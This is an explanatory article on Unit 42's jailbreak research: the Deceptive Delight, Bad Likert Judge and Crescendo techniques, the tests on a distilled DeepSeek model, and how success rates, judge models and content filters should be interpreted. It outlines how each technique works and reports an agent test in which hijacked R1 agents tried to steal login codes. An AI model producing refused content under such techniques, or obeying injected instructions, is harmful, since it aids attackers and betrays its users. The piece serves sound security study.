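# Wendi Whitmore and Unit 42's research on jailbreaking language models, including DeepSeek

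## Who did the research and what a jailbreak is

Unit 42 is the threat research and incident response arm of Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company. Between October 2024 and January 2025, it published three studies of jailbreaking, which means getting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce material it normally refuses to produce. Two of the studies introduced new techniques, which Unit 42 named Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge. In the third, the researchers tried both techniques, and an existing one called Crescendo, on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable models had just shaken the financial markets. Wendi Whitmore, whose name often comes up in connection with this work, led Unit 42 for several years and is now Palo Alto Networks' Chief Security Intelligence Officer.

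Deceptive Delight came first, and Lakshmanan (2024) reported it on 23 October 2024 in *Researchers Reveal ‘Deceptive Delight’ Method to Jailbreak AI Models*. It places an unsafe subject among harmless ones in a friendly conversation. Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight* reports an average success rate of 65% across eight models, though this figure depends a good deal on how the researchers scored the answers.

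Bad Likert Judge followed on 31 December, according to PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails*. It exploits a model's ability to rate how harmful a text is. A Likert scale is the questionnaire scale that runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers' stated reason for publishing, in Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge*, is that work on such methods helps defenders prepare for attacks.

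Unit 42 published its DeepSeek study, *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, on 30 January 2025 and clarified its wording the next day. The study tried three existing jailbreaking techniques on a new target, which the technology press was covering widely at the time. All three got past the model's refusals.

### Unit 42 and its parent company

Palo Alto Networks sells security products to organisations. The products protect networks, cloud systems and "endpoints" (individual laptops, phones and servers), and automate some of the work of teams that watch for break-ins. In *Innovation Nation*, her testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Whitmore (2025) said the company served more than 70,000 enterprises in over 150 countries.

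The company also sells protection against the risks of AI itself, which matters for reading the jailbreak studies. One product, AI Access Security, lets a firm see which AI applications its employees use and block the ones it has not approved. The trade calls the use of unapproved tools "shadow AI". Palo Alto Networks' *DeepSeek Unveiled* (2025) explains that the product automatically classes every new AI application as unsanctioned, so that a cautious firm can block it by default. The company calls its general approach, and a set of its products, Secure AI by Design. By the autumn of 2026, its home page, Palo Alto Networks' *Leader in Cybersecurity Protection & Software for the Modern Enterprises*, opened with tools for governing AI coding agents.

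The DeepSeek study ends by recommending Palo Alto Networks' products and Unit 42's AI Security Assessment, so the company stood to gain if readers found the results worrying. Vendors with similar interests do much of the published research in computer security. This interest does not make the results wrong, but it is relevant to how the company framed them and which remedies it chose to mention.

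Unit 42 began in 2014 as a team of researchers who tracked hacking groups and malicious software. It takes its name from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, according to Business Post's *Life, the universe and everything*. In April 2021 Palo Alto Networks expanded the team with the consultants of Crypsis, an incident response firm it had bought the year before. The consultants were handling more than 1,300 incidents a year, according to the company's *Wendi Whitmore leads new Unit 42 organization* (2021).

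Since then the unit has done two kinds of work. Its consultants investigate break-ins at organisations and help repair the damage; Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025) draws on 500 major incidents of this kind in 38 countries. Its researchers study threats and publish their findings, including the jailbreak studies. Those studies are laboratory tests in which Unit 42's own staff attacked the models, and the DeepSeek study cites no case of a criminal using these techniques against anyone. The unit's long experience of real break-ins is a reason to take its staff seriously on security, but it isn't evidence of how often jailbreaks do harm.

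### Whitmore's role and its dates

Whitmore began her career as a special agent in the US Air Force and was later an executive at the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike and at IBM, according to her Palo Alto Networks biography, *Wendi Whitmore*. At IBM she ran the incident response and threat intelligence teams. Palo Alto Networks announced on 20 April 2021 that she would lead the enlarged Unit 42. Her title there was senior vice president for Unit 42 (Cyber Consulting and Threat Intelligence), according to the World Economic Forum's *Wendi Whitmore*.

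Whitmore probably gave up that post around the end of 2024, between the first study and the third, though the date is not public. An episode of the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast introduces her as senior vice president of Unit 42 and also covers the compromise of the software supplier Blue Yonder, which happened in November 2024. So she very probably still ran the unit when Deceptive Delight came out. By 31 January 2025 a colleague, Sam Rubin, had a similar title. The notes to Palo Alto Networks' podcast *Inside DeepSeek’s Security Flaws* (2025) list him as senior vice president of consulting and threat intelligence at Unit 42, whereas *Sam Rubin*, a speaker biography for a 2024 event, lists him as vice president for global operations. Titles are imperfect evidence, though, and the two executives may have overlapped.

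Whitmore had her current title, Chief Security Intelligence Officer, by the spring of 2025, when the host of theCUBE (2025) interviewed her at the RSAC security conference and remarked that the role was new. She described the job as "bringing our intelligence insights to life for our clients" and said it involved spending more time than before on partnerships with governments. She testified to Congress under the same title on 28 May 2025 and still held it on 5 November 2026, when Jackson (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks*, published an interview with her. The interview covered the speed and number of AI-assisted attacks and AI agents that misbehave inside companies, but not jailbreaking.

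Whitmore has made no known public statement about Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge or the DeepSeek tests. Her testimony includes one sentence on jailbreaking, about publicly available models in general, and she did not mention DeepSeek or any of the techniques. As a manager, she was responsible for what Unit 42 published while she ran it, but the findings are not otherwise hers. News items or summaries that present them as "Whitmore's research" credit her with more than the record supports.

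### Who wrote and who spoke

The Hacker News (2025) credits Bad Likert Judge to six people at Unit 42: Jay Chen, Wenjun Hu, Yongzhe Huang, Yang Ji, Akshata Rao and Danny Tsechansky. Press reports on the other two studies credited the unit or the company. Calcalist's *Palo Alto uncovers DeepSeek AI's dark side* attributed the DeepSeek tests to researchers at Palo Alto Networks. Lakshmanan credited Deceptive Delight to Unit 42, while SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives* credited it to Palo Alto Networks.

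The people who explained the DeepSeek results in public came from different parts of the business. Kyle Wilhoit, Unit 42's director of threat research, discussed them with Rubin on the company podcast. Rubin, from consulting, also told *The Wall Street Journal* that DeepSeek was "more vulnerable to jailbreaking" than other models. Reposts such as Kowatek's *DeepSeek’s R1 reportedly ‘more vulnerable’ to jailbreaking than other AI models* (2025) brought the remark to a wider audience. Anand Oswal, the senior vice president for network security, represents a part of the company that sells products. He presented the findings to customers on 30 January, the day the study appeared, in Palo Alto Networks' *DeepSeek Rise Shows AI Security Remains Moving Target* (2025), as part of a broader argument about how firms should handle new AI models.

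### What counts as a jailbreak

A language model learns to write from a very large body of text, some of which covers weapons, fraud and malicious software. Developers therefore train the model further to decline certain requests. These refusals are the model's built-in safeguards. They are learned tendencies, closer to habits than to the rules in a conventional program, so a model that declines a request in one form may grant it in another.

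A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Multi-turn jailbreaks, such as Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo, spread the attempt over several messages. The user gets text from a model they already have permission to use, without breaking into a computer or stealing a password.

Models often have protection beyond their built-in safeguards. A company that offers a model as a service can add a content filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model and what comes out, and can block either. In the Bad Likert Judge study, researchers tested six models, from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. As The Hacker News reported, the technique raised the share of successful attempts by more than 60% on average, compared with simply asking for the forbidden material. Content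 filters then cut that share by an average of 89.2 percentage points. Taken literally, the second figure means that at least about nine in ten attempts succeeded without filters and at most about one in ten succeeded with them. A model that is easy to jailbreak when tested without filters may therefore be fairly well protected in the product people use.

Writers use the word "guardrail" for both layers. Unit 42's DeepSeek study uses it for restrictions in the model itself. Palo Alto Networks' *DeepSeek Unveiled*, published within weeks of that study, uses it for controls that a firm places around an AI application, and Computer Weekly quoted Oswal on organisations that would allow only "heavily guardrailed use" of new models. The claim that a model "lacks guardrails" could therefore mean that it seldom refuses, or that nobody has put a filter in front of it. The model's developer can fix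 the first problem with more training, while a customer can fix the second by installing a filter, possibly one that Palo Alto Networks sells.

### Prompt injection is a different problem

In a jailbreak, the user defeats a model's safeguards to get output they are meant to block. Suppose a developer trains an AI homework tutor to refuse to write pupils' essays. A pupil who talks it into writing one anyway has jailbroken it.

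In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI application will read, such as a web page or an email, and the application follows them against the interests of its user or operator. The Hacker News describes a mild case from an investigation by *The Guardian*, in which hidden text on a web page could make ChatGPT's search tool summarise a product favourably even though the visible reviews on the same page were bad. This would mislead a user who had done nothing unusual.

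The search tool didn't produce anything forbidden in that case either. A favourable product summary is ordinary chatbot output, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not have helped. An application can be hard to jailbreak and still be easy to hijack, so a company worried about hijacking learns little from a jailbreak test.

Journalists often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In its report on Deceptive Delight, SecurityWeek described prompt injection as how researchers get past a chatbot's refusals, and The Hacker News treated a form of jailbreaking as one type of prompt injection. This is partly understandable, since people commonly use "prompt injection" for any input crafted to make a model misbehave. All three Unit 42 studies are about jailbreaks in the narrower sense.

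### Open-weight and distilled models

Unlike the models behind ChatGPT, DeepSeek's are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Both Unit 42 and Oswal call DeepSeek's models "open source", a looser term, and Oswal added that the technology is light enough to run on ordinary hardware. The download includes only the model's built-in safeguards. Someone who runs the model on their own machine decides whether to add a content filter, and with some skill can train the refusals away.

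A distilled model is a smaller model that developers train to imitate a larger model's answers to many questions. It can gain much of the larger model's skill and costs much less to run. But it learns to refuse requests only if its training material includes refusals or the developers add separate safety training. Unit 42 tested one of the largest and most popular distilled DeepSeek models, not the full-size model behind DeepSeek's own chatbot. The researchers wrote that they had no reason to expect the web-hosted versions to respond differently.

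The same word has since taken on a political meaning. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese firms of training their models on huge quantities of output taken from American models without permission. The method is the same, but the agencies say the larger model belongs to an American competitor, whereas in Unit 42's study it was DeepSeek's own.

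## Deceptive Delight and the meaning of a 65% success rate

Deceptive Delight places a harmful request among harmless ones, where a language model may overlook it. Press coverage led with the technique's average success rate of 65%. Unit 42 measured that rate on unnamed models with their content filters switched off, and used another language model to judge which attempts succeeded.

### How the researchers ran the test

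Unit 42 wrote 40 unsafe topics by hand, in six categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "dangerous". For each topic, the researchers prepared five test cases with different harmless material around it. They ran every case five times because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. That makes 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 attempts per model, or 8,000 across the eight models, some open source and some proprietary. The researchers withheld the models' names to avoid giving a false impression of any provider.

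The 8,000 conversations were too many to read by hand, so the researchers used a judge model, a language model that scores the tested model's answers. It scored harmfulness, meaning how unsafe the content was, and quality, meaning how relevant and detailed it was in relation to the unsafe topic, each from 0 to 5. An attempt counted as successful if both scores were 3 or higher.

An answer that scores 3 for harmfulness and 3 for quality counts as a success. One that scores 5 for harmfulness but only 2 for quality, perhaps because it contains one vile sentence and little else, fails despite its higher total. An answer with two 5s counts the same as one with two 3s, so the success rate is the share of answers that met the threshold, however narrowly.

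Unit 42 set its threshold for a successful jailbreak at the middle of the scale. According to its appendix, the success rate is highest with the threshold at 1 or 2 and drops sharply for all eight models at 5. The appendix calls estimates of this kind "inherently subjective". If the researchers had counted only the most harmful and most detailed answers, the same 8,000 attempts would have produced a success rate much lower than 65%.

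### What they found

Deceptive Delight succeeded in 64.6% of attempts on average, compared with 5.8% when the researchers asked about the unsafe topics directly. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers* reported that the technique's success rate ranged from 48% to 80.6% across individual models. Models that complied more often with direct requests also tended to be more vulnerable to the technique.

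The starting rate was low partly because the researchers first checked that their topics were harmful enough for most models to refuse when asked plainly. But they tested the same topics on the same models with and without Deceptive Delight, and the success rate was eleven times as high with it.

Violent topics had the highest success rate in most models, while sexual and hateful ones had much lower rates. Unit 42 suggested that this was because developers guard more strictly against sexual content and hate speech, but warned that its choice of topics, or how the judge scored severity, might have skewed the comparison. That warning is important because forty topics in six categories averages fewer than seven per category. Also, in the Bad Likert Judge study two months later, Unit 42 got hateful content out of three of its six models in 85% to 93% of attempts, which casts doubt on the idea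 that hate speech is especially well guarded.

The average harmfulness score rose by 21% and the quality score by 33% between the second message and the third. A fourth message brought no further gain, and for some models the scores fell. The researchers believe that by then the conversation contains so much unsafe text that it triggers the model's safeguards.

### What the number can support

The study is good evidence that a simple technique could often defeat the built-in safeguards of several leading models in 2024. The jump in success rate from 5.8% to 64.6% is too big for chance to explain, though the exact figure of 64.6% is much less certain.

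The 8,000 attempts provide less information than 8,000 independent ones would, because the five runs of each test case are near-copies of one another and the five test cases for each topic share its subject. If all the attempts were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. If all the attempts on a topic succeeded or failed together, the study would amount to 40 observations and the margin would be about 15 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that 40 topics written by one team differ from what real attackers would ask for.

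Unit 42 averaged over its five repeats, so the 65% is close to the chance that a single attempt works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many jailbreak studies instead try each request repeatedly and count it as a success if any attempt works. This inflates the success rate, because a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In one of their tests, they repeated plain harmful requests up to 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and an older Llama model eventually complied with 83% of them. Because the 65% reflects single attempts, it understates what a patient attacker could achieve by retrying.

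The judge is a weaker point. Chouldechova and her colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes feed into the result:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly passes × (1 − true rate))

A judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 20% of failures would measure a true success rate of 50% as 55%, which is close enough for most purposes. But it would measure a true rate of 5% as 23.5%, nearly five times too high. Deceptive Delight's judge can't have wrongly passed 20% of the failures among answers to direct requests, or the baseline would have been higher than 5.8%. However, most of those answers were presumably plain refusals, which are easier to score than a long story in which a weapon appears among family celebrations.

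Unit 42 did not report checking its judge against human readers of these conversations. It relied on other people's results, including a 90.7% agreement between a judge model and human-checked answers in JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that such results carry over from one kind of test to another. In that study, human labellers read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and agreed about only 1,437 of them. Four other judge models then did little better than chance, on average, at telling the harmful answers from the rest. Some of the attacks in the study make thousands of attempts and keep whichever answer a judge rates most harmful, so they tend to collect the judge's mistakes. Unit 42 didn't select answers this way, and its judge may have been much better, so the study doesn't show that 65%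 is too high. It does mean that the agreement figure from JailbreakBench offers little reassurance.

Even with a perfect judge, the quality score would not fully measure real danger, because it is based on relevance and detail, and a detailed answer can be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which many supposed jailbreaks had produced invented or useless instructions. So the 65% is the rate at which models stopped refusing and wrote something that looked harmful and specific. The share of answers that would have helped anyone do harm is unknown, and probably lower.

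Because Unit 42 didn't name the eight models, outsiders can't rerun the test on them, check whether a provider has since fixed the problem, or use the results to choose a product.

Unit 42 wrote that Deceptive Delight targets unusual cases and doesn't reflect typical use, and that it believes most AI models are safe when people operate them responsibly. It asked readers not to take the findings as evidence that AI is inherently unsafe. It also thought it unlikely that language models will ever be completely immune to jailbreaks.

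### How much content filters change the picture

The researchers turned off the content filters to test the models' own training, so the study has no figure for Deceptive Delight with filters on. Three of Unit 42's other studies give some idea of how much difference filters make.

The most direct evidence comes from Bad Likert Judge, which used 1,440 cases. The researchers checked the judge model's scores against their own hand scoring, and about 85% of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks really were. They then repeated the test with every available filter on and at its strictest setting. Unit 42 reported that the success rate fell by an average of 89.2 percentage points, which can't be right, because even the most easily jailbroken model had an unfiltered success rate of only 87.6%. The researchers probably meant a relative cut of 89.2%. Since the unfiltered average was around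 70%, that would leave a success rate of about 7% or 8%.

Finished products did much worse than that. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, published in February 2025, describes manual attacks on 17 popular AI websites. The researchers judged the answers themselves and jailbroke all 17 sites in some way. On safety goals, such as getting the product to write malicious software or encourage self-harm, multi-turn techniques succeeded in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts, depending on the goal, while single-message techniques averaged 20.7% to 28.3%. Attempts to extract personal data or the model's training data almost never worked.

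The researchers acknowledged that this comparison favours multi-turn techniques, because they compared the two they considered most effective with a broad mix of single-message ones. The best single-message technique beat both, with success rates of 52.1% to 73.9%. Deceptive Delight was not in the test, but Bad Likert Judge was, and it succeeded in 45.9% of attempts on safety goals. Bad Likert Judge therefore worked roughly 70% of the time on bare models, 46% on finished products and perhaps 8% behind the strictest filters. The models, topics and scoring differed between the studies, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that many companies ran their products with filters well below full strength, or with none.

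One reason may be that strict filters also block innocent users. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* (2025) compared the filters of three large cloud platforms, all at their strictest settings and in front of the same model, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks stopped by the input filter | 53% | 91% | 92% |
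| Harmless prompts blocked by mistake | 0.1% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Harmful answers that got through with only the output filter on | 5 of 123 | 1 of 123 | 6 of 123 |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also raised 125 more false alarms. Most of its false alarms were on ordinary maths questions. The result in the last row is due more to the model than to the filters, because the model's own training stopped 109 of the 123 jailbreaks before an output filter was needed.

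But all 123 jailbreaks were single messages. A request spread over a conversation and surrounded by harmless material may be harder to catch, and Unit 42 expected the harmless parts of a Deceptive Delight conversation to mislead filters as well as models. Strict filters would probably have reduced the 65% success rate a lot, but perhaps by less than these single-message results suggest.

### How others received the study

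The trade press reported the 65% figure accurately but was less careful about the test conditions. SC Media reported that the researchers had removed the filters. SecurityWeek did not mention this, and neither did ITPro's *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models*, although ITPro did give the 5.8% baseline. ITPro's headline attributes to hackers an ability that only researchers had demonstrated, on models without their usual protection.

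SC Media also compared the result with a figure from Pillar Security, another security company, which found that about 20% of real-world jailbreak attempts succeed. Pillar's figure covers many techniques tried by all sorts of people, while Unit 42's comes from specialists testing unfiltered models on topics they chose, so the difference doesn't show that Deceptive Delight is three times as effective as the average jailbreak.

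Keysight, which makes test equipment, reproduced Deceptive Delight and in June 2025 added it to BreakingPoint, a product that customers use to test their defences, according to Keysight's *Camouflage & Distraction*. This confirms that others could make the technique work, but it doesn't confirm the 65% success rate, because Keysight published no rate.

Academic researchers have cited the study but done little to test it. In *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) credit it to Jay Chen and Royce Lu and cite it on general points, such as the difficulty of detecting disguised requests, but they use a new set of 500 prompts for their own experiments. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that also handle images, lists the study in its references.

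### How well current models resist

The models in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. The best current models are far harder to jailbreak, at least on the most dangerous subjects. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, attacks 54 models with single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks requesting help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a single chemical weapons attempt succeeding at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Gemini 4 Neon's figure was 6.2%.

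These rates aren't directly comparable with Unit 42's 65%, because developers concentrate their defences on such weapons and Unit 42's topics included harassment and other lesser harms. The rates are also for a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts.

Other tests from 2026 found much weaker protection. Researchers at the technology company Cisco tried to get information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. No model resisted fully, and success rates reached 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*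 (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, whereas jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

Some of the spread reflects real differences between models, and some reflects differences in method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and rules for when to stop. Small samples also make the rates imprecise. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one of five. Two out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%. All three jailbreaks worked on the first message, so they reveal little about multi-turn attacks.

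Filters have improved as well, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the strongest known attack on the filters Anthropic uses gets past them almost every time. They also found that jailbreaking degrades the answers of more capable models less. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on standard tests, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. A successful jailbreak is therefore more useful to an attacker now than it was in 2024.

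Testers have also begun to measure excessive caution. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis describes an index it launched on 1 December 2026. The index measures whether a model's refusals hold under common jailbreaking techniques and whether the model still answers harmless questions. A filter like Platform 3's, which blocked maths questions, would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

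Some new models have hardly any resistance to jailbreaking. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill had bypassed the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts. This was more than a year after Unit 42 first tried its techniques on a DeepSeek model.

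## What the DeepSeek tests showed

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. Unit 42 published its jailbreak tests ten days later. The tests showed that people with little expertise could jailbreak a DeepSeek model. They didn't establish how often this works or whether DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than competing models, although some journalists reported that they were. Other researchers produced better evidence on both points.

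### What Unit 42 did

Unit 42 developed two of the three techniques the researchers used. Microsoft researchers devised the third, Crescendo, which gradually moves a conversation from a harmless subject to a forbidden one, often in fewer than five exchanges.

Unit 42 listed seven scenarios. Four involved malicious code or other help with hacking, one involved phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), and two involved instructions for making dangerous or illegal items. The researchers used Bad Likert Judge in three scenarios and each of the other techniques in two. They also reported that Crescendo worked on other topics, including hate speech and misinformation.

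The model refused a direct request for a phishing email, and its first answers during the jailbreaks were often too general to be very useful. Follow-up questions got it to give more detail, and all three techniques eventually succeeded.

It's less clear how much the answers would have helped a criminal. Unit 42 conceded that much of the information was already easy to find online, but argued that a model could save an attacker time by putting it together. The researchers called one of the scripts "semi-rudimentary" and did not report running any of the code.

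### A demonstration without a rate

Unit 42 reported "significant bypass rates" but did not publish the figures. It also did not say how many attempts it made or how it scored them, so readers can't tell whether a scenario worked on the first attempt or the twentieth. It tested no other company's model for comparison.

A few successful jailbreaks are little evidence of how vulnerable a model is, because these techniques already worked on other models. At Deceptive Delight's average success rate of about 65%, three independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. The researchers would almost certainly have found similar examples even if DeepSeek's model had been no weaker than the average model in their earlier study. Even seven successes in seven attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 59%.

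Unit 42 did not list the clarifications it made to the text on 31 January, so some press reports may reflect an earlier wording.

### Whether the result applies to DeepSeek's own chatbot

There were good reasons to doubt Unit 42's assumption that DeepSeek's web-hosted versions would respond like the distilled model it tested.

DeepSeek's hosted service has a content filter, which DeepSeek describes in the safety section of its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The service uses a list of keywords to flag suspicious conversations, and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, checks them against a set of rules. The service can then withdraw an answer that breaks the rules. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the filter raised R1's share of safe responses from 35.0% to 89.3%. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 questions, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%.

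These figures need some caution because DeepSeek was assessing its own product. The paper also uses data from April 2025, so the filter may have worked differently in January. DeepSeek said the HarmBench score was low partly because R1 readily supplied copyrighted song lyrics. But the filter more than doubled the model's safety score in these tests, so any claim about the hosted service should account for it.

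Related models can also differ a great deal in their built-in safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Unit 42 tested a distilled model, which differs from both, so the full-size R1 could have been easier or harder to jailbreak.

The hosted chatbot could also be jailbroken. In the same week, the threat intelligence company KELA jailbroke R1 in a series of tests, some of which used the web search feature of DeepSeek's own app, according to KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025). So Unit 42 was probably right that its techniques could work on the hosted version, but its tests didn't measure how often they would.

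### Was DeepSeek easier to jailbreak than its rivals?

Unit 42's published study can't support Sam Rubin's claim that it was, since it tested no rivals, but several other organisations did make comparisons.

The most informative early test came from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and ran an automated jailbreaking program on several models, with each model set to give its least random output. A request counted as a success if the program found a jailbreak for it, and people helped check the results. The assessment cost less than $50.

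| Model | Requests jailbroken |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% |

Futurism reported the figure for Llama, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave those for Claude and o1. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini as the share of requests each model blocked, which is almost certainly a mistake. Readers who commented on Cisco's post objected that its chart showed GPT-4o doing little better than DeepSeek, and one put ChatGPT's failure rate at 86%.

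DeepSeek came last, but it did worse than Llama by only two requests, which could easily be due to chance. The seven-request gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4o is probably real. Claude and o1 were far more resistant than these three. DeepSeek's 100% also isn't comparable with Deceptive Delight's 65%, because Cisco's program could keep looking for a jailbreak that worked.

Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised its safety. Their test couldn't establish this, and Llama's result is evidence against it, because Meta had far more money to spend. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* offers a simpler explanation, that R1 had not had extensive safety training. Cisco, like Palo Alto Networks, had a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers used a method similar to its AI Defense product's and recommended that companies buy third-party guardrails.

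KELA's evidence was thinner, since it published examples but no success rates. On 27 January, KELA called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, mainly because some jailbreaks from 2023 still worked on R1 but no longer worked on GPT-4 in their original form. DeepSeek's failure to block these well-known prompts is a real failing, but it doesn't show how the two models would compare against new ones. In one example, R1 produced a table of private details about OpenAI employees, which GPT-4o refused to do. KELA acknowledged that the details appeared to be false.

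Enkrypt AI, another security company, did compare R1 with other models. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) found that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and four times as likely to produce insecure code. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* reported that Enkrypt got harmful content from R1 in 45% of its tests. If both figures describe the same tests, o1's rate was about 4%. The ratio is large partly because o1 was unusually resistant, as Cisco's results also suggest. Enkrypt AI found R1 about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, but three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* described the findings as preliminary.

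The strongest evidence for a gap came eight months later, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI considered R1-0528, an update of R1, to be DeepSeek's most secure model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

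CAISI also tested how agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, respond to prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow injected instructions as agents built on leading American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that in one such test, R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for American models.

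The comparison wasn't entirely even. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's filter wasn't used. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 can't be downloaded, so CAISI must have used them through an online service, where filters may have helped them. Filters can change the ranking. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench results, R1 scored higher than GPT-4o (72.7%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (83.3%) with its filter, and far below both without it. But filters probably don't explain all of CAISI's gap. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, and Ticong put the American compliance rates at 5% to 12%.

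CAISI also had a political mandate from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to read the framing carefully, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for framing to explain.

R1 was therefore much easier to jailbreak than the best-defended American models. The claim that it was easier to jailbreak than American models in general is weaker, because Llama 3.1 did about as badly in early 2025. A model's country of origin also didn't matter much once attackers could retrain it. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, found that retraining removed the safeguards of R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku equally easily.

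### How the press reported the tests

People were describing DeepSeek as unusually weak before Unit 42 published anything about it. Fortune (2025) quoted KELA's comparison with ChatGPT on 29 January. Several more reports followed within two days, and journalists tended to cover them together.

Axios combined Unit 42's tests with Enkrypt AI's and with the security company Wiz's discovery of an unprotected DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. The exposed database was a conventional security lapse, unrelated to jailbreaking, and DeepSeek fixed it before Wiz published. Only Enkrypt's research supports the headline's comparison with American models, but a reader could easily attribute that comparison to Unit 42 as well. Axios also wrote that Unit 42 had jailbroken R1, without mentioning that the model was a distilled version, though it did add that American models can be jailbroken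 too.

Calcalist went further, reporting that Unit 42's test had shown protections to be "particularly easy to bypass in the case of DeepSeek", though the test didn't compare DeepSeek with other models. It also described the target as DeepSeek's chatbot. Computer Weekly's *AI jailbreaking techniques prove highly effective against DeepSeek* called the whole platform "highly vulnerable" and referred to an incendiary device as "improvised explosive devices". "Highly effective" is a fair paraphrase of Unit 42's language about high bypass rates, so Unit 42 is partly to blame for the overstatement.

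SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* gave the most measured account and showed that DeepSeek was not the only vulnerable model. It reported a new jailbreak of GPT-4o from the same week, and KELA's finding that the old prompts that worked on DeepSeek also worked on a new model from Alibaba, another Chinese company.

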